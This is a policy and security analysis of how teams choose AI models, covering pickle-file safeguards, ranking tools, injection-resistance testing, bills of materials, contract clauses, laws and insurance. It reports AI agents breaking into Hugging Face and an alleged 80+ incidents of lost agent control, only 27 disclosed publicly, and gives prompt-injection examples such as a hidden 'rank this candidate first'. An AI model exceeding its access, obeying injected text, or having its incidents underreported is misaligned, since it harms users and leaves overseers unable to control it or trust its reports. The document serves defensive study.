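The setting has existed since 2022 but was off by default for years. In version 2.4, PyTorch began warning that the default would change. It turned the setting on by default in test builds in November 2024 and in regular releases from version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki justified the change partly by citing a case in which a ByteDance intern hid hostile code in saved models to attack a large training cluster. PyTorch called the new default an important security improvement and warned that it would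 break some existing programs.

Files that hold only weights load as before. Files that store a whole model as a Python object now fail unless the developer turns the setting off, and some others load only after the developer approves particular functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model would not load with the setting on. The maintainers of Flair, a library for processing text, dealt with such failures by turning the setting off inside the library, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

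The new default may also affect which model a team picks. A developer who compares models on functionality alone will notice within minutes if one doesn't load, but could easily miss a warning on the model's page. The developer may then try another model or set "weights_only=False" to load it anyway. None of these studies counted how often developers do each, so the effect on model selection is unknown.

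The safeguard itself has had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a hostile file run code even with the setting on, so developers who had turned it on before it became the default were less safe than they thought. Version 2.6 fixed that flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes another that could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as still vulnerable. One of those packages is version 2.6, which has the safer default.

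Other defaults have since become stricter. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* explains that the library now asks users to confirm before running code from a repository that isn't on their trusted list. Previously it could run the code after only a warning. A change shown by SemanticDiff, a code-review tool, turns on "weights_only" for file loading in two scripts in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and cites PyTorch's recommendation as the reason. This is a small piece of evidence that one library's default can influence other projects.

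Much of the remaining exposure comes from two convenience functions, "pipeline" in Hugging Face's Transformers library and "YOLO" in Ultralytics. Programs used one of them in 272 of the 553 unsafe load paths, and neither offers a safeguard against malicious pickle files. If the maintainers of both libraries added a safeguard, they could protect nearly half of the paths, and the 817 projects studied would only have to update.

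Nguyen and colleagues also found that programs written for Keras, TensorFlow and several other libraries often fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions. Those functions would be a good place to warn developers when a public database has flagged the model they are about to download. Tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot already warn developers about software packages with known flaws, but the researchers found no equivalent for models. They suggest hardening the shared functions but did not test the idea.

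Fitting a stricter loader to each library can make it less disruptive. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models legitimately need, and allows only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. That is a better result than PyTorch's setting achieved on the same models, but a team with a deadline might still turn off a safeguard that rejects about one in five harmless models.

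### Tools that rank models

Selection tools are built on the assumption that teams would choose better with better information. HugSelect, the research tool by Joonbakhsh and colleagues, covers 71,274 models. A user describes a project in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into weighted criteria, relying on phrases such as "must support" and "ideally". HugSelect scores every model on each criterion, adds up the weighted scores, and shows how much each criterion contributed. It also tests whether the ranking changes when the weights rise or fall by 20%. But if the user never mentioned security, its weight is zero, and the 20% test leaves it at zero.

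HugSelect can include security in its ranking of models, but only through online comments. A model's security score is the share of its security comments that are positive, and it needs at least three security comments to get a score. The researchers found 472 security comments, so at most 157 models, or about 0.2% of the collection, could have a security score. Three positive comments and no negative ones would give a model a perfect score, even if none of the commenters had tried to attack it. The researchers leave vulnerability reports to future versions. Adding the flags that already appear on Hugging Face would probably improve the tool more than collecting more comments.

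Joonbakhsh and colleagues tested HugSelect on 44 cases from published research in which scientists had picked a model for a particular task. HugSelect's top ten suggestions included the scientists' model in 61% of cases, while versions of the chatbots that are now old scored 64% (Claude), 52% (ChatGPT) and 39% (Gemini). Removing the quality scores drawn from comments lowered HugSelect's figure to 41%. Ten people with a background in AI or computing also tried the tool for ten minutes and rated it useful and easy to use.

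This method can't show whether HugSelect leads to more secure choices, and it could even give a lower score to a version that did. If some of the scientists had picked models with unsafe files, moving those models down the list would make HugSelect's rankings match the scientists' choices less often. A better test for this purpose would be to give two groups of developers the same project, show security results to only one group, and compare the models they pick.

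### Knockout rules before scoring

Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026), in *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, propose a framework, developed in Brazil, that rules models out before comparing them. A model must pass five tests:

- Its maker publishes technical documentation.
- People can oversee its use.
- It resists prompt injection.
- Its provider does not train on what users type.
- The data stays where Brazilian data protection law allows.

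Models that pass all five get a weighted score out of 10, in which robustness and cybersecurity count for 25%. Someone in the company has to want the rules and enforce them, so the framework is better suited to firms that already fear a fine or a breach.

The pilot compared two unnamed models, a commercial model in the cloud and an open-weight model on local machines. The researchers gave each model 20 prompts designed to draw out insecure behaviour, and two people rated the answers from 1 to 5. The cloud model scored 8.72 and the local model 7.13, but the rules disqualified both. The cloud provider processed data in Europe without an explicit basis under Brazilian law. The local model followed an injected instruction in one scenario, and its public documentation was incomplete.

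Quintino and colleagues argue that without the knockout rules, a company might have picked the local model despite its failure. But a plain weighted sum would have picked the cloud model, which scored higher, so the rule that changed the outcome in this pilot was the one about where data goes. With both models ruled out, the company would have had to find a third candidate, add protections around one of these two, or relax a rule.

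One injection scenario is also too little evidence to disqualify or approve a model. In the Gray Swan competition described earlier, attacks on the weakest model succeeded 8.5% of the time, so a model that weak would pass a single attempt more than nine times out of ten. The researchers chose the weights themselves and kept only the agreed ratings, so readers cannot check how often the two raters differed. They plan to add more models and have experts review the weights.

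### Lists of what a model contains

An AI bill of materials is useful mainly after a team has chosen a model. When somebody discovers a flaw in a model or a package, a company with complete bills can search them and find every affected product. A bill could also help a team choose between models if it held enough information.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much these documents hold. They used a tool from OWASP to generate bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool reads a model's Hugging Face page, fills in a standard form, and scores the result out of 100:

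| Part of the bill | Points available | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as format and version | 20 | 100% |
| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.8% |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.0% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40.0% |
| Model-card information, such as training data and limitations | 30 | 19.5% |

The average total was 54.3, after deductions for missing important fields, and the best bill scored 68.7. Even these scores are inflated, because the tool fills in the required fields itself and so every bill starts with 20 points. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) were meaningful. Technical limitations appeared in only 16.7% of the bills.

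Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, since many model cards have a section on intended use. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) gives a clearer example. The OWASP tool listed one model's energy use as missing, although it had found the technical paper that reports it. When Xu and colleagues followed such links for 26 code-writing models, the average disclosure score rose from 1.77 to 2.82 out of 5. They studied ethical sourcing, such as consent and working conditions, but security results in a linked paper would be just as easy to miss.

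A complete bill of materials still would not show that a model is secure. It could accurately list the training data, the licence and every software package even if the model follows instructions hidden in an email. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes bills in which the maker digitally signs each component, so that a buyer can detect whether anyone has altered it since. The paper cautions that "trusted" in this sense does not mean secure. A component that already had a flaw when the maker signed it would still carry a valid signature.

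None of this research examined whether buyers read the bills or choose differently because of them. A bill would be more useful for model selection if it included the results of attacks on the model, the number of attempts, how success was judged, and any warnings from the parent models it was derived from.

### A selection procedure

A company can combine these measures in a procedure that is short enough for teams to follow:

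1. Someone with the authority to refuse a model sets a security minimum for each kind of use, before anyone sees benchmark scores.
2. The team checks files and contracts. For a downloaded model, it looks for a SafeTensors copy and any code that comes with it. If only a pickle file exists, it can run scanners such as ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, which *Beyond F1* (2026) compares, and open the file on an isolated machine. For a hosted model, it reads the provider's terms on storing and using data.
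3. The team tests the remaining models on its own tasks, including attacks where the use calls for them.
4. It chooses among the models that pass on functionality, cost and ecosystem fit.
5. The chosen model goes on an approved list, with its exact version, its permitted use, what it may access and the date of the test.
6. The team repeats the test when the version or the permissions change.

The minimum should depend on the damage a failure could do. These are examples:

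| Use | Possible minimum |
|---|---|
| Sorting public news articles | Safe files or an acceptable provider, with no attack test |
| Answering staff questions about customer records | Data terms that customers would accept, or the company's own servers |
| Writing code | No more insecure programs on the team's tasks than the current model produces |
| Reading strangers' email and acting on it | At most six successes in 200 attacks, and human approval before anything leaves the company |

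The last limit separates good models from bad ones fairly well. If attacks are independent, a model that fails on 1% of them will pass the test more than 99% of the time, one that fails on 5% will pass about once in eight tries, and one that fails on 10% will almost never pass. The test can't distinguish 3% from 4%, but that difference rarely matters for the choice. Real attacks are not independent, so the team should spread the 200 attacks over many scenarios rather than reword one attack 200 times. It should also keep some attacks private and replace others regularly.

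A rough budget for three candidate models, assuming that a working day costs $800, might be:

| Work | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting minimums, checking files and contracts | 2 | $1,600 |
| Writing 50 ordinary tasks and 200 attacks | 5 | $4,000 |
| Running the tests and reading the results | 2 | $1,600 |
| Each later retest | 1 | $800 |

The first round costs $7,200. Running 250 tests on each of three models, at 10,000 tokens per test, uses 7.5 million tokens, which adds only about $38 in model fees at $5 per million. A team that changes versions every month would spend another $9,600 a year on retests, for a first-year total of $16,800. Retests are worthwhile because a new version can be less secure than the old one, as GPT-5.6 Luna was for code.

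Whether this procedure is worth its cost depends on the project. In the earlier example, where a breach would cost the team $1.5 million, switching from model P to model Q cut expected losses by $30,000 a year but gave up $20,000 of other advantages. The net gain of $10,000 is less than the procedure costs, so a single team in that position would be right to skip most of it and rely on safe defaults, a check of files and contracts, and tight permissions. If three similar projects shared the tests and the approved list, each would pay about $5,600, which is less than its $10,000 gain. An approved list therefore makes much more sense for a company with many AI projects than for a start-up with one.

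The procedure also needs clear owners, since many companies haven't settled who is responsible for AI security. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that could help. It consists of a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric for rating the work, and a template for the final report. The paper uses "assurance" to mean a review of how people built and run a system as well as of its results. Such a review can start before release and aims to improve the system, while an audit, in the paper's usage, mostly checks results afterwards.

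The table of responsibilities is the part most relevant to model selection. A company could use it to record who sets the security minimum, who runs the tests, who can refuse a model and who pays for the extra work. That would expose any conflict between the product and security teams, but wouldn't remove it unless the budgets changed too.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early signs that it is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But they applied the framework themselves, and they don't claim to show that a better process causes better results. The framework also covers AI systems in general. They prefer outside reviewers because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, but say that qualified people inside a company can use it too.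 Anderson's experience with commercial security laboratories suggests that an outside reviewer whom the product team hires and pays may be little more independent than a colleague.

There is no direct evidence yet that an approved list changes which models teams use. It seems likely to do so, because a list can make a tested model the quickest to adopt, and most of the developers Hermann and colleagues interviewed already relied on secure defaults from their frameworks and cloud providers. The effect would probably reverse if approval took weeks, since teams that add models every month would bypass the list. A company can check for this by comparing its bills from model providers with the list and counting the unapproved models.

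## Outside pressure from buyers, law and insurers

A company that loses little from a breach has little reason to pay for the tests behind a list of approved models. Customers, lawmakers, courts and insurers can change that by making the company bear more of the loss. Lawmakers can also force model makers to disclose what they know about their models' weaknesses. Several such measures took effect in 2026. Bans on particular models necessarily narrow a team's choice, but there appears to be no published evidence that the other measures have changed which models teams choose.

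### An open letter from a bank

In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer publicly criticised the bank's software suppliers in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). Opet urged them to give security at least as much priority as launching new products. He also asked for continuous evidence that their protections work, saying annual compliance checks were not enough. Annual checks would work especially badly for AI models, since many teams update theirs every month.

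The letter is about software that suppliers run for their customers over the internet, and it mentions AI only briefly. One example is an AI calendar tool with access to company email, which could expose confidential messages if an attacker compromised it. The obvious remedy is to limit the tool's access, whichever model it uses. Opet set no deadline or penalty, although the bank had isolated some compromised suppliers from its systems after incidents in the previous three years.

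Shashoua (2025), in *Third-Party Risk Alarm*, reports that the letter prompted a lot of discussion at the RSA Conference, a large security gathering, and well beyond it. But nobody seems to have published a count of suppliers that delayed a release, tightened their default settings or replaced a model because of it. A supplier that wanted to keep the bank's business might well start rerunning attack tests after each model update, though this is only a reasonable expectation.

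### Conditions in US government contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, can write its demands into contracts. Its clause on large language models took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products that the government buys and that handle government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), describe its main terms:

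- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes it perform worse.
- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
- If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

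On a $2 million order, that last term could cost the contractor $500,000 on top of the lost business, so a contractor has good reason to avoid a model that might fail the government's tests. But neither account of the clause mentions a minimum score for resistance to manipulation. Although the government could test for this resistance under "safety" or "other factors", a contractor comparing two models can't know in advance what result would pass.

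The seven-day notice could be more useful, because a single test before purchase cannot catch problems introduced by later updates. If a maker's update leaves an agent easier to manipulate, the agency should hear about it within a week and can switch the agent off. But the contractor has to notice the change first, and that depends on somebody repeating the tests.

Contractors can show compliance through subcontract terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of how they vetted them. None of this requires anyone to test a model by attacking it. A contractor could have complete paperwork and still supply an assistant that forwards invoices to strangers, and the paperwork might even make people less likely to test the assistant. The government's right to run its own tests guards against this only if agencies use it. The clause has applied for less than two months, so it is too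 early to tell whether they will.

The annual US defence policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it acquires, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and its certification scheme for contractors. The law also requires it to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy. The framework could include a minimum standard for resistance to prompt injection, or it could deal mainly with servers and passwords, in which case it would hardly affect the choice of a model.

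### Bans by country of origin

Another section of the same defence law, enacted in December 2025, does restrict which models some teams can use. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban also covers contractors, and it names DeepSeek and its backer, the Chinese hedge fund High Flyer. The Secretary of Defense can allow exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

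Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the ban also covers successors to the two named companies' AI and may cover technology from companies in which High Flyer indirectly owns 20%. Contractors and their suppliers will probably have to certify that they comply, and a false certificate could expose them to a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. Even a contractor that never compares models on security therefore has a strong reason to find out who made the one it uses.

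A model's country of origin is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how well the model resists manipulation. CAISI's tests support the case against DeepSeek, whose agents were much more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. But a ban on Chinese models would also exclude Kimi K2 while allowing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded little more than half as often as attacks on Gemini in the Gray Swan competition.

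Supporters of a ban can reply that a Chinese provider may have to give its government access to customers' data, and that a maker could hide a backdoor that ordinary tests would miss. Government access to data is a matter of provider security, and the danger largely disappears when a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The danger of a backdoor remains, so a ban makes more sense for a weapons system than for a tool that sorts public news articles. In both cases, the contractor still has to compare the permitted models on security.

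How much the ban hurts buyers depends on what it rules out. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, so the Pentagon may lose little by giving up DeepSeek. A contractor that had adapted a Chinese open-weight model to its own data could lose much more.

GSA's approach to the origin of AI systems has become less strict. An early draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, later welcomed a shift towards screening foreign ownership by risk (PSC, 2026). Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the possible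 exclusion of open-source AI.

Under the final clause, contractors do not have to apply the foreign-control requirements to fully open models, whose makers publish the architecture, parameters, code and training data. Models are not exempt if only their parameters are public. The distinction makes some sense for backdoors, because outsiders can search published training data for signs of tampering, but it does not address prompt injection.

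There is no public count of contractors that have dropped a model because of the ban. Outside defence, warnings about DeepSeek seem to have deterred few people. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. However, that rise came before the ban, and downloads don't show how many people put the models into working products.

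### Which laws reach the teams that choose

The laws that matter most here differ in whether they bind the teams that choose models or only the companies that make them:

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | December 2, 2027 (stand-alone systems); August 2, 2028 (systems built into products) |
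| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of products with digital elements | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Makers of products with digital elements | Build products securely and assess them | December 11, 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
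| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

Article 15 of the AI Act can bind a team that uses a model it did not build. If a company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, and sells it under its own name, the company is the provider of that system even if OpenAI made the model inside. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses, such as an applicant who hides the sentence "rank this candidate first" in a CV. The company could meet the requirement with a more resistant model, protections around the model, or both.

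That duty was to apply to stand-alone systems, such as this one, from August 2, 2026, and to systems built into products from August 2, 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026. The trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products.

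The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards that turn the law's general terms into practical steps, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Without a standard, "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity could mean that one attack in 20 succeeds, or one in 1,000. A company can start testing now but can't be sure what result will satisfy a regulator. Article 15 also doesn't cover most ordinary products, such as a support chatbot or a coding assistant.

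The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of hardware and software sold in the EU. From December 2027, it requires makers to take care that components from other companies don't make their products insecure. A downloaded model built into an app seems to be such a component, so this duty could become a direct legal reason to check a model's files.

So far, only the reporting duties apply. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. This timetable suits an unsafe file loader, which the maker can patch, better than prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

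The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that makers must report problems even in products they sold before the law applied and no longer support. But they don't have to search their old products for flaws. A company that never tests its email assistant is less likely to learn of an attack, and so less likely to have anything to report. So the reporting duty on its own gives careless companies little reason to start testing.

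Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security software and benefits when companies worry about deadlines, but it did not run the survey.

### How disclosure by makers could help

The three American state laws apply to a handful of large AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts New York's threshold at more than $500 million in annual revenue and its fines at up to $1 million for a first violation. A start-up that builds a chatbot on one of these developers' models has no duties under any of the three laws, even if it chose the model carelessly.

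The start-up could still benefit from what the developers publish. If a developer's safety framework promises certain tests before each release, a buyer can ask for the results and notice when they are missing. Incident reports could reveal a pattern of failures that the developer would rather not disclose, if the states let buyers see the reports. The Illinois audits may help most. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state had required annual independent audits of these developers. The audits will be less useful if developers can choose the least demanding auditor, as vendors did under the Common Criteria.

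These laws mainly address catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer could obey all of them without publishing how often its model follows instructions hidden in an email. Even when developers publish such rates, buyers often cannot compare them because the tests differ. A law that required every large developer to run the same test, with the same number of attempts and the same criteria for success, would be much more useful to a team choosing between models.

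The Cyber Resilience Act could also help buyers learn about security flaws. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) suggests that having to report flaws to EU regulators may push suppliers to fix them and tell customers. A team that learned that attackers were exploiting its model's loading library could update the library or change models the same day. No study has yet checked whether customers have received more warnings since September.

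### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of following rules is the same for a small supplier as for a large one. The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act alone is more than 80 pages long, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If lawyers, records and assessments cost $300,000 a year, a supplier with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.03% of it on compliance, while one with $3 million spends 10%. The small supplier may give up on the market even if its model is more secure.

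Buyers can add to this effect. A purchasing department that needs certificates and signed statements will get them fastest from a large cloud provider, because its lawyers have already prepared them for other customers. Teams might then move towards well-known models, which an observer could mistake for greater concern about security.

The American state laws largely avoid the problem because they apply only to large developers, but they also require nothing from the individuals and small companies that post most of the models on a hub. GSA's clause is harder on small firms. PSC asked the agency to reduce the burden on contractors and said it would be unworkable to pass the clause's duties on to the developers of open-weight models. A contractor may have no agreement with those developers, since anyone can download their models without signing a contract.

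The final clause partly addresses this objection. Only subcontractors that handle government data now have to accept its terms, so a developer that only published a model is probably exempt. The contractor that chose the model remains responsible for implementing the clause, which is sensible because the contractor is the party that can test the model on the actual task.

### California's suit against OpenAI

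On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a legal claim for interference with rights shared by a whole community. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

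OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents would bring it to $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting a million misled users would bring it to $5 billion.

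The case tests supplier liability, but it is only partly relevant to model selection because California is suing over OpenAI's own experiments, not over a flaw in a product that a customer bought. If a company's email assistant forwards invoices to a stranger, a win for California would not by itself let the company recover its loss from the model's maker. A win might even weaken the company's incentive to choose a secure model, if managers concluded that the maker would pay for any breach.

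The claim about misleading the public matters more to buyers because most teams rely on makers' accounts of their own testing. A maker that risks penalties for false reassurance has a reason to be accurate. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, public reports covered at most about a third of the incidents. A ruling against OpenAI could lead makers to disclose more, though lawyers might instead advise them to promise less and publish fewer details.

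### Insurers

Insurance could affect model selection if premiums depended on the model. In the earlier example, model B costs a firm $100,000 a year more than model A and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 4% to 2%. The firm bears 30% of that loss. If an insurer covers the firm's share and charges the same premium for both models, the firm no longer gains anything from B's greater security. If the premium instead equals the expected claims, it is $120,000 a year with A and $60,000 with B, and the $60,000 saving still doesn't cover B's extra cost.

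If a law made the firm liable for the whole loss, the premiums would be $400,000 and $200,000, and choosing B would save the firm $100,000 a year overall. Insurance can turn liability into a yearly bill that a product manager will notice, but the premiums don't reflect losses for which the firm isn't liable.

Most insurers have not got that far. In September 2026, the research organisation RAND published a report based on insurers' official filings. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, summarises its division of the American market into three groups:

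- Some insurers exclude AI losses. Berkley filed an exclusion for certain specialist policies that covers every aspect of a company's use of AI. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. RAND had no data on how many have done so.
- Some cover AI losses explicitly. AXA XL covers the poisoning of training data for firms that develop their own AI applications, and Coalition covers security failures that involve AI.
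- The largest group has policies that neither include nor exclude AI, so a customer may find out only after a loss whether it has cover.

An exclusion leaves the firm to bear the loss, which should make the firm more careful, but only if somebody there knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, says that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

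Insurers also have little data for telling a secure model from an insecure one. RAND examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI, and 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Neither set contains many cases like a hijacked email assistant. Insurers usually price by a customer's general security measures instead, but Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that figure, but if it is even roughly right, a discount for strong passwords and staff training would reward the wrong precautions.

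An insurer might also penalise a secure model for being popular. RAND warns that many customers may depend on the same model, so one failure could lead to claims from all of them at once. To spread that risk, an insurer might prefer some customers to use a less common model, even if attackers manipulate it slightly more often.

Specialist firms such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company may come closest to basing premiums on security controls. The company both certifies and insures AI agents, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Its certificates could give customers a reason to test their agents, but there seem to be no public figures on how much using a more attack-resistant model lowers the premium.

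Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect explicit AI cover to grow like cyber insurance, which started small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. If they are right, insurers could start asking applicants which version of a model they use, what it can access, and how many attacks succeeded in its last test. After a few years of claims, insurers would be able to see whether the more resistant models cost less to insure.
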